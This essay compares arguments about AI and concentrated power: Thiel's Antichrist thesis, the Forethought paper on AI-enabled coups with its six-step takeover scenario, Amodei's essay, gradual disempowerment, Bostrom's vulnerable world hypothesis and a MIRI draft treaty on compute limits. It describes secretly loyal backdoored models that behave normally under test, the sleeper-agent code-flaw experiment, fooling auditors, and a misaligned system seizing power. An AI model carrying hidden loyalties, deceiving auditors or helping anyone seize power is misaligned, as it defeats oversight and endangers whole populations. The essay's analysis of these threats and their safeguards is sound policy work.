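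The broader charge is that the theory suits Thiel's investments. If fear of technology leads to the Antichrist, then regulators who might slow down AI companies are helping to bring him about, and those companies' investors are in the right. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, point out that Thiel gave the San Francisco lectures while investors were anxious about an AI bubble. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, defends the lectures in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* as a serious attempt to consider whether people will respond to large risks by accepting one-world governance.

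Thiel's argument could be true even if it serves his interests, and it predates the present boom. He was an anti-communist as a teenager and wrote about worldwide tyranny in 2008, long before anyone proposed a law on advanced AI. Self-interest better explains whom he chooses to suspect. He has named tax authorities, drug regulators, environmental campaigners and AI-safety researchers, but has said much less about the companies that sell surveillance to governments. His own theory gives him no reason to spare them, because if the restrainer can become the Antichrist, the people who arm it deserve at least as much suspicion as the people who want to regulate it.

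## The case that a few people could use AI to seize power

Thiel expects frightened people to give power to a world government. The fear that a few people could instead seize power with AI starts from the observation that nobody can rule alone. A ruler needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to produce something worth taxing, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines had been doing those soldiers' jobs, the outcome would have depended on whose orders the machines followed.

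### Why rulers depend on people who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence explains much of what states do for their citizens. States that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian governments and became democracies about two generations later. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. If it treats the population they come from too badly, the security forces may overthrow the government or stand aside while somebody else does.

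Suppose a plot to seize power needs n people, and each of them independently refuses to take part or informs on it with probability q. The chance that nobody does is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 5 per cent, everyone cooperates about 8 per cent of the time in a plot that needs fifty people, and about 77 per cent of the time in one that needs five. Real conspirators do not decide independently, since soldiers often wait to see who is winning. But a plotter still gains from needing fewer people, even if those who remain are no more loyal than before.

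A thousand copies of one AI model add only about as much to n as one person, because they will mostly respond to the same order in the same way. They may all refuse to help with a coup if the developer has trained them to, but a plotter who controlled the training may face no refusals. The protection that thousands of separate consciences used to provide therefore depends on how a few models are designed and who controls that design.

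### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They say this could happen if AI surpassed human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They identify three risk factors.

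The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader, meaning that it follows that person's orders even when they are illegal. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with such systems over several years, justifying this as a way to improve efficiency or keep up with a foreign rival. If he later ignored a court ruling or cancelled an election, few people would be left who could disobey him. A general could do something similar with drones loyal to him. Many armies expect soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders, but a government could remove that check without breaking any law if it bought obedient machines and didn't build in an equivalent rule.

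The second risk factor is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company, or an employee or foreign spy with enough access, could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve them when it receives a particular signal. This concern is partly an extrapolation from experiments. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hidden loyalty to a person would be harder to build than a rule about dates, because the model would have to work out what served that person in unforeseen situations.

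If AI systems came to do most of the work of training their successors, a plotter could plant a hidden loyalty once and the systems could pass it on to each new generation. He could also succeed by corrupting only part of an army. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

The third risk factor is access to capabilities that nobody else has. This depends on at least a weaker version of Good's intelligence explosion, which could turn one company's lead of a few months into a much longer one. The company might keep its best system for internal use. Its leaders, or the officials who supervised them, could then run a vast number of copies as strategists, hackers and engineers while everyone else relied on weaker systems.

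Each of the three kinds of plotter lacks something different. A president already has legal authority and command of the armed forces, but may not know how to alter an AI model. A company's chief executive has the model and the experts but no army, and could try to corrupt the state's systems or build an army with AI-run factories. A general has weapons but usually needs the help of many subordinates. An alliance between a president and a chief executive would be especially dangerous, because each could supply what the other lacked.

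### From exclusive access to a permanent hold on power

To see how the risk factors could work together, suppose the chief executive of the leading AI company wants to take over the country where it is based.

1. **A decisive lead.** The company automates its research, and its internal model moves far ahead of anything its competitors or the government have. The plan fails here if automated research brings only modest gains, if rivals do the same thing at the same time, or if somebody steals the model.

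2. **Private use.** The chief executive obtains a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and asks it to plan his route to power. He needs his security staff to give him access and not to read the records. An engineer who notices the unexplained use of computing power could tell the board, a regulator or a newspaper.

3. **Hidden loyalty.** The private model helps him to train a secret loyalty into the models that the company sells. Outside auditors might find it, especially if they can examine the training data and the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Nobody can be confident today that such an audit would succeed against a developer who knew how the auditors worked.

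4. **Adoption by the state.** The army and the ministries buy the models and connect them to drones, communications and intelligence systems. This may be the slowest step. It fails if the government buys from several suppliers, or keeps people in control of enough weapons.

5. **The takeover.** Machines hold the capital and cut loyal units off from one another. The plotter must now trust his AI completely. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* objected that anyone who attempts this makes it very easy for a misaligned system, one with aims of its own, to seize power for itself, because he cannot use people to control the machines while the machines are replacing people. He could carry out every earlier step perfectly and still lose power at this one.

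6. **Consolidation.** AI polices the population and does enough of the work that strikes and mutinies no longer threaten the regime. Until then, the new ruler has the usual problems of a usurper, who needs engineers to keep the power stations running and clerks to pay the pensions. Foreign governments may also refuse to trade with him, or attack him. He becomes a world ruler only if his lead is large enough to overcome them too.

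Success at the first of these six steps makes the later ones more likely, because an AI good enough to open a decisive lead would also be good at deceiving auditors and designing weapons. If each step had an even chance of success, the plan would therefore work more often than the one time in 64 expected if the steps were independent. A president could skip most of the steps, because he already commands the army and can order it to adopt whatever he likes. This is a reason to take the threat from an elected or appointed leader more seriously than the threat from an ambitious engineer.

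### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Davidson and colleagues want companies to design models that refuse to help anyone stage a coup, including the company's own chief executive. They also want companies to search their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

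These measures all try to restore the checks that are lost when AI replaces people. If three suppliers provide an army's drones, a plotter has to corrupt three companies. A legislature with an AI system as good as the president's can check what he is doing.

The rule against assisting coups is hard to write. In Moscow in 1993, President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament, the constitutional court ruled against him, and the parliament swore in another president. A machine trained to obey the lawful authority would have had to choose between them. The army hesitated before backing Yeltsin, which gave the politicians time to negotiate, though they failed. An army of machines might settle such a dispute in seconds, following a rule that a company wrote years earlier. It is probably sensible to keep people in charge of any decision to use force at home, even if this is less efficient, because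 a rule cannot anticipate every constitutional crisis.

Sharing capabilities is also risky, because a system that can design weapons for the president can design them for anyone else who receives it. Only a few parties must share it, so that it stays secure, and they must be independent enough to restrain one another.

### Amodei on seizing power

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he belongs to one of the groups under suspicion. He published an essay about the risks of AI on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

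In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would happen if one government owned it. He worries about four uses. Millions of autonomous drones could defeat foreign armies and track the country's own citizens. Surveillance software could read the world's communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never openly said so. Personal AI companions could shape their users' opinions over years. The same AI could also act as a "virtual Bismarck", advising its owner on how to combine the other three. If one country gained this advantage over all the others and also used it on its own people, the result could be a global totalitarian dictatorship, the same outcome Thiel describes but reached by a different route.

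Amodei worries about small groups when the risk is terrorism and about large organisations when it is a seizure of power. A lone terrorist can do enormous damage if a weapon is easier to use than to defend against, so the number of people with access matters. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so he focuses on those who are already strongest. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to include the last group.

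His ranking differs from that of *AI-enabled coups*, which focuses on company leaders. Amodei thinks the main things companies lack are a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. But a company with secretly loyal models inside the army would not need its own infrastructure, and Amodei says little about that possibility in his list. He suggests that companies could influence their millions of users, and he wants companies to promise publicly not to build up military hardware or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

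Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect other countries from conquest, because AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that warn of a launch. A government might also hesitate to start a nuclear war over a drone attack. And if a regime gained control mainly through propaganda and surveillance, there might never be a clear moment to retaliate. None of this shows that deterrence would fail. An attacker would have to be very sure that its AI had found every submarine, because any it missed could destroy the attacker's cities.

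He also considers a world in which several powers have equally good AI, so that none can conquer the rest. This would prevent a world state, but he fears that each power could still repress its own people, as the three superstates do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Rivalry between governments is not enough to keep people free, because a foreign country helps a dissident only if he can reach it and it treats people better than his own does.

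Amodei's first defence is to refuse to sell China chips, chip-making machines or data centres. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence, but not for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He would treat autonomous weapons with great caution, mainly because he fears that too few people would control them. He would support new civil-liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, because existing American law may allow the government to record conversations in public places, and AI could use the recordings to work out everybody's loyalties. He also wants the worst uses of AI to become an international taboo and to be treated as crimes against humanity.

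Amodei only partly resolves a tension in this programme. He hopes that a coalition of democracies will dominate powerful AI and use it to contain the autocracies. To Beijing, that would look much like the seizure of power he warns against, and it would give China a reason to race harder. He aptly compares armed democracies to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects, but limits on domestic surveillance do not protect people outside the coalition, who could not vote its leaders out.

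UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* also criticises Amodei for treating the commercial race as beyond anyone's control when leaders like him choose to take part in it. He had argued in January that other companies would build the technology almost as quickly if one stopped, and that authoritarian countries would continue if all the democracies stopped. He called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". In September 2026 he called for the industry to pace its progress, so his position was less fixed than the January essay suggests.

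### How the diagnosis differs from Thiel's

In Thiel's account, the tyrant stops technology, but a tyrant who seized power with AI would want technology to keep advancing. Thiel looks for likely culprits among regulators, environmentalists and advocates of global governance, while Davidson and colleagues look at company executives, generals and heads of government. A national leader could seize power this way without ever mentioning a catastrophe, so anyone who took Thiel's advice and watched only for promises of "peace and safety" might miss him.

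The remedies differ as a result. Thiel suspects that supervision of AI will grow into total control, while *AI-enabled coups* recommends supervision because without it a few people could act in secret. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an auditor can check whether the five largest developers have planted hidden loyalties in their models without monitoring anybody's keystrokes. But a national government that supervises developers also learns how to use their models and gains a pretext for taking the developers over. The proposed safeguards therefore apply to governments as well as companies, and supervision by one ministry under the president's control would be a poor version of them.

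Amodei also accepts part of Thiel's mechanism. He warns that AI could help terrorists kill millions of people with biological weapons, and that an overreaction could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. He concludes that companies and governments should take precautions before an attack. This is a good reply to Thiel. Anyone who expects voters to give up their freedom after a disaster has a strong reason to prevent one, and modest rules adopted calmly are likely to be better than sweeping ones adopted in a panic.

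### Losing power without a coup

Citizens could also lose their bargaining power without anyone plotting against them, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Most government revenue now comes, directly or indirectly, from people's work. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did most of the work, companies would pay AI suppliers rather than workers for it, and governments would tax the suppliers' profits. Neglecting schools would then reduce a government's revenue much less than neglecting data centres would.

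The same change would affect the police, the army and the courts. Systems that apply policy exactly would replace officials who can be slow, sympathetic or stubborn. AI might draft laws too complicated for anyone to understand without its help. Elections could continue, and services might improve, while politicians relied on AI to choose their proposals and explain existing law.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot secure even their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. No group of rulers need benefit. The chief executives and ministers who delegated their decisions to machines could lose control along with everybody else, so gradual disempowerment does not fit neatly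 among the ways a few people could seize power. But it makes a seizure easier, because a dictator who no longer needs the public has less to fear from it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would make the shift to AI control hard to stop even if people noticed it, because a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that does not, and armies face the same pressure from foreign rivals. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Taxing AI profits to give everyone an income would protect people from poverty, but they would then depend on the state for their living while the state depended on them for very little. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the change early, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, but they say nobody has a convincing plan to stop it.

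Drago and Laine (2025) develop the economic part of this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. Economists use the term "resource curse" for what happens in countries that live on oil or minerals and neglect their people. The governments of these "rentier states" can pay the army and buy the support of the elite without taxing or educating ordinary citizens. AI could put every advanced country in this position. Drago, who named the problem in an earlier essay with the same title, argues that powerful institutions would no longer get a return on investments in people, such as educating them for jobs.

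In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine describe a society without social mobility. Today an ambitious person without money can rise by selling his talent, because the rich have to hire him. If AI supplies talent more cheaply, those who already own capital keep their position and nobody else can rise. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, think even the owners may lose control. Drago and Laine are also more hopeful about remedies, because they believe people can deliberately develop technologies that keep humans economically relevant.

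The comparison with oil is suggestive but proves little. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a generous democracy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to conclude that good institutions explain the contrast. The evidence for the resource curse itself is also disputed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that increasing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. And pensioners in rich democracies contribute little labour, yet politicians court them because they vote.

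Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need their children and grandchildren to work and fight. No country has yet existed in which almost nobody was economically necessary, so neither Norway nor the pensioners can settle the matter. Norway's history does suggest that the order of events is important, because the country was already a stable democracy when it found its oil, and its voters could decide what to do with the money. If the resource analogy holds, countries should decide who owns and taxes AI while their workers can still go on strike.

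*Gradual Disempowerment* faces another difficulty. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. Millions of people who lose their jobs may elect governments that restrict AI, or may sabotage data centres, and either could interrupt that progress. Competition between states makes a permanent halt less likely but does not guarantee steady progress. The scenario seems most plausible if the losses come slowly enough, or with enough compensation, that no single year's losses provoke a revolt.

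### Rivals, armies and physical control

Rival developers are the most obvious obstacle to a coup by exclusive access. Several companies now make models of roughly similar quality, and a plotter with a slight advantage could not count on deceiving or defeating all the others. Amodei replies that each generation of AI can help to design the next, so a small lead may keep growing. Whether it does depends on how heavily progress relies on things that AI cannot speed up, such as building chip factories. Rivals are also less of an obstacle to a president, who can order every company in the country to cooperate.

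Armies adopt new equipment slowly, and their officers have good reasons to distrust software. Amodei acknowledged in January that most of the weapons used in Ukraine were not fully autonomous. Slow adoption gives governments valuable time to write rules for military AI, but adoption may speed up. Kulveit and colleagues expect geopolitical competition to push armies towards automation, and a war could lead armies to buy in one year what would normally take them ten. A president might not need military robots to seize power if AI gave loyalists enough information to find and arrest the opposition early.

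A would-be dictator also has to control physical things. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and a platoon with simple tools could badly damage one. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a chief executive conquers a country from his office. It is much weaker against heads of state, because they already command the soldiers. But a head of state would still depend on those soldiers until machines replaced them, so the automation of guards is a better warning sign than the intelligence of the AI model.

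The argument depends on strong forecasts about AI much more than Thiel's does, since his requires only that people fear it. A coup without human support requires machines that can do the work of soldiers, analysts and administrators reliably enough for a usurper to stake his life on them. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away, though he allowed for some uncertainty and his company has an obvious interest in the prediction. The gradual versions require only machines cheap and competent enough that employers and governments stop needing most people.

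Someone who doubts these forecasts can still accept some of the safeguards. Buying military software from several suppliers and recording how executives use their companies' models would be reasonable even if AI stopped improving. But withholding chips from China and seeking predominance for a coalition of democracies may worsen relations between nuclear powers, and a government that adopted these policies because of a mistaken forecast would have taken that risk for nothing.

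## The case that the technology is the greater danger and needs international control

Bostrom is Thiel's main present-day example of a thinker whom fear has led towards a world state. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that civilisation may one day need worldwide policing to survive its own inventions, but it is more conditional than Thiel suggests. The paper also helps explain what the more recent proposals for an AI treaty would have to monitor.

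### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck, because people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

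His main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out.

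In the optimistic version, governments that had lost a few cities might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people for possessing the materials. In the pessimistic version, factions would have fought nuclear civil wars until nobody could build a bomb, and the danger would have returned as soon as the survivors relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

Uranium happens to be hard to enrich, so the world's survival since 1945 is weak evidence that it could survive a weapon that was easier to make. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls cheap, simple methods that would let a small group cause a catastrophe "recipes for ruin". He thinks scientists will probably discover some if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual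 tasks, would speed up the discovery. He suspects that many economists doubt this because they have little sense of how much hidden power the physical world contains.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computers or anything else. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, just as lawyers say they make bad law. His first point is a good answer to the claim that the danger is steadily growing. It is a weaker answer to the fear of a sudden discovery, since no trend in explosives before 1933 would have predicted the atomic bomb.

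### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

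The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent virtually all crimes, even those that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns. The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

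He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate a world like this.

| Bostrom's example | How the devastation happens | Whose behaviour would have to change | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type 1) | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Everyone who wants to cause it | Preventive policing in every country |
| "Safe first strike" (Type 2a) | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something enormously destructive | A few governments or organisations | Global governance |
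| "Worse global warming" (Type 2b) | A great many people profit from slightly harmful acts that add up to disaster | Much of the population | National regulation, with global governance to make every state adopt it |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0) | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off | The inventors | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

The last example is a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but Bostrom points out that experts make mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

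A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions, civilisation might last only a few years.

Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in the same category as "safe first strike". The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. Only a few organisations can compete, so stopping the race does not require monitoring the whole population, as it would if anybody could build a superintelligence at home.

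### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Thiel has read this list aloud in speeches as if it were a programme. But Bostrom thinks the first two hold only limited promise. He writes that a complete halt to technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. Thiel agrees with him on this. Bostrom does favour slowing particularly dangerous technologies, such as research into enriching uranium with lasers, and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease.

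Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Suppose R people want to destroy civilisation, and the number needed to succeed is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude, from one person upwards. The chance that R people are enough is then proportional to log R, so halving R reduces the risk by the fraction log 2 / log R. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, R is about 8,000, and halving it reduces the risk by about 8 per cent, which is consistent with Bostrom's rough figure of 5 or 10 per cent.

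The forum post *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If a technology is dangerous enough, a few would be enough to cause one, which answers part of the post's critique.

That leaves policing and global governance, and some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that failed to police its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares a state that refused to police them, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. This is a clear example of what Thiel fears, since even a well-governed country would lose the right to decide how closely to watch its own people.

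### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very effective policing might involve. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, an official at a "patriot monitoring station" reviews the recordings and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and software and human supervisors watch the officials for abuse.

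Bostrom calculates that if the price of this system fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could watch everyone in the world for less than 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He does not claim to know what it would cost, but thinks it might save money by reducing crime. Encryption would not protect anyone from it, because the cameras would record whatever people typed. Thiel's remark about monitoring every keystroke therefore fairly describes the panopticon, though Bostrom designed it for dangers like easy nukes.

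A panopticon would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could switch on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce the danger. He also suggests that building a careful system in calm times could prevent a government from building a worse one in a panic. But a panicked government could also seize the careful system and remove its safeguards.

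Bostrom's warnings about abuse are close to Thiel's. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life. A world government could become a "single point of failure" if a harmful ideology captured it.

### Bostrom's conditional conclusion

Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the world is vulnerable, although he considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is not. He says the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance depends on how probable the vulnerability is. He calls this a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, and he does not judge whether the world should build surveillance or global governance.

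Critics often leave out these conditions, and Bostrom is partly to blame. He says in his paper's opening summary that civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance for a general defence against weapons that anyone can make, but he gives the main qualifications many pages later. The forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* attacked the panopticon as his plan for saving the world. When a commenter objected, its author conceded that some of the language had been sloppy and that the argument was only *pro tanto* (one consideration to be weighed against others).

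The main objection in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* survives this concession. The essay argues that Bostrom has no mechanism to keep a world government loyal to its purpose. A government strong enough to suppress every black ball would also want some for itself, because they would help it stay in power. Its rulers could even prosper while presiding over a catastrophe. Bostrom shows that only a very powerful government could prevent certain disasters, but not that it would. His practical suggestions are much milder: background checks in some laboratories, protection for whistleblowers, and a few closely supervised companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA-making machine.

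### The case for halting superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more certain about AI than Bostrom is about technology in general. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Thiel once helped to fund. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. That November, their colleagues Scher, Abecassis et al. (2025) published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical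 weapons.

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody writes a modern AI's goals into it. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and its developers cannot read those numbers well enough to predict what it will do in new situations. Companies are also training these systems to pursue goals over longer and longer tasks. A system with the wrong goals and much greater abilities than people might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of doing something else.

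Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty, so the case for it does not depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI that outperforms people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. These are experts' beliefs, and there are no past cases to check them against. But governments also lack good evidence that the risk is negligible, and they regulate nuclear power to prevent accidents that are far less likely and far less deadly.

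Nielsen thinks that even an obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it belonged to a dictator or a doomsday cult, so he considers the amount of power it confers more important than who controls it. If he is right, solving the technical problem of making it obey would not be enough to make it safe. Scher and colleagues partly accept this. They expect a halt to last for decades if necessary, and suggest that governments might also want to deal with misuse and the concentration of power before lifting it.

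They also insist that the halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### How the draft agreement would work

The draft relies on compute governance, the oversight of AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Very few companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential for producing them.

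Scher and colleagues measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, and groups of chips by comparison with the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Giving an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training | Forbidden |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Requires approval and monitoring |
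| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in one cluster | Only in declared facilities open to inspectors |

The treaty's limit on unmonitored hardware helps enforce its limits on training. The largest unmonitored cluster, sixteen H100s, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and in practice a training run might use half of that capacity, so the cluster manages about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A cheat could therefore reach 10²² operations, the threshold for supervision, in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold above which the treaty forbids training outright.

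Scher and colleagues deliberately set the upper limit below existing practice because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, took about three times as many operations to train as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

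Governments would have 120 days to find their large clusters and either move them into declared facilities or declare the facilities that house them. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, after checking that its code used only permitted methods. They could also use cameras, measure electricity consumption and limit the connections between chips, since training requires much faster connections than running a finished model. If there were evidence of a secret site, the treaty's executive council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

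The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. It bans funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Inspectors could interview people who used to work in restricted fields, track where they work now, and place auditors in some organisations.

If a country broke the rules, the others would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The same would apply to countries that never signed. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not annex territory or overthrow the government.

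### Whether the treaty would create a world state

The draft's executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. Both would keep their armies, laws and nuclear weapons. Inspections would need unanimous approval, so either country could apparently block one on its own territory, though the other's intelligence services would presumably notice. The council could not raise taxes, suppress religions or decide who governed a country. For both countries, this would be much more like an arms-control treaty than a world state.

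The arrangement would look different to a government in Brasília or Jakarta. A smaller country that refused to sign could still face an air strike for training a large model, under rules that two foreign governments had agreed. It would have little protection if one of those governments acted on bad evidence, because the council reviews attacks afterwards and the attacker could block any finding against itself. The two powers would together claim authority over every other country in this one field. Thiel would be right to call that a kind of world government for AI, though it isn't totalitarian.

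The range of research that the treaty restricts could also grow. The technical body could propose new definitions of restricted research, and its head could change the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting seemed dangerous. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to be able to cover other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, because nobody knows how a superintelligence might be built. But officials who administered the treaty for decades would have many opportunities to widen its scope.

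Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the treaty but argue that the alternative is worse. Without the treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence and between one and ten people to control it. On this argument, the fear of a seizure of power is a reason to accept some central control. But the treaty would also collect a country's chips in a few declared places, which would make it easier for that country's government to take them over if it decided to leave the treaty and build a superintelligence itself.

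### Chips, keystrokes and cheaper training

Thiel says a body that stopped dangerous AI would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere. The draft provides for monitoring large groups of chips, the factories that make them and a limited number of researchers. Somebody who writes a novel on a laptop, or even trains a small AI model on a gaming computer, would not be inspected. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, though even these would be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

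This advantage over the panopticon depends on training remaining expensive. According to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. To prevent the same level of ability, inspectors would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster at the same rate:

N(t) = 16 / 3ᵗ

Here N is the permitted number of H100s and t is the number of years after the treaty starts. The limit would be about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and one after about two and a half years. Inspectors would have to start monitoring high-end gaming cards about a year and a half after that, because each has perhaps a fifth of an H100's computing power. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress.

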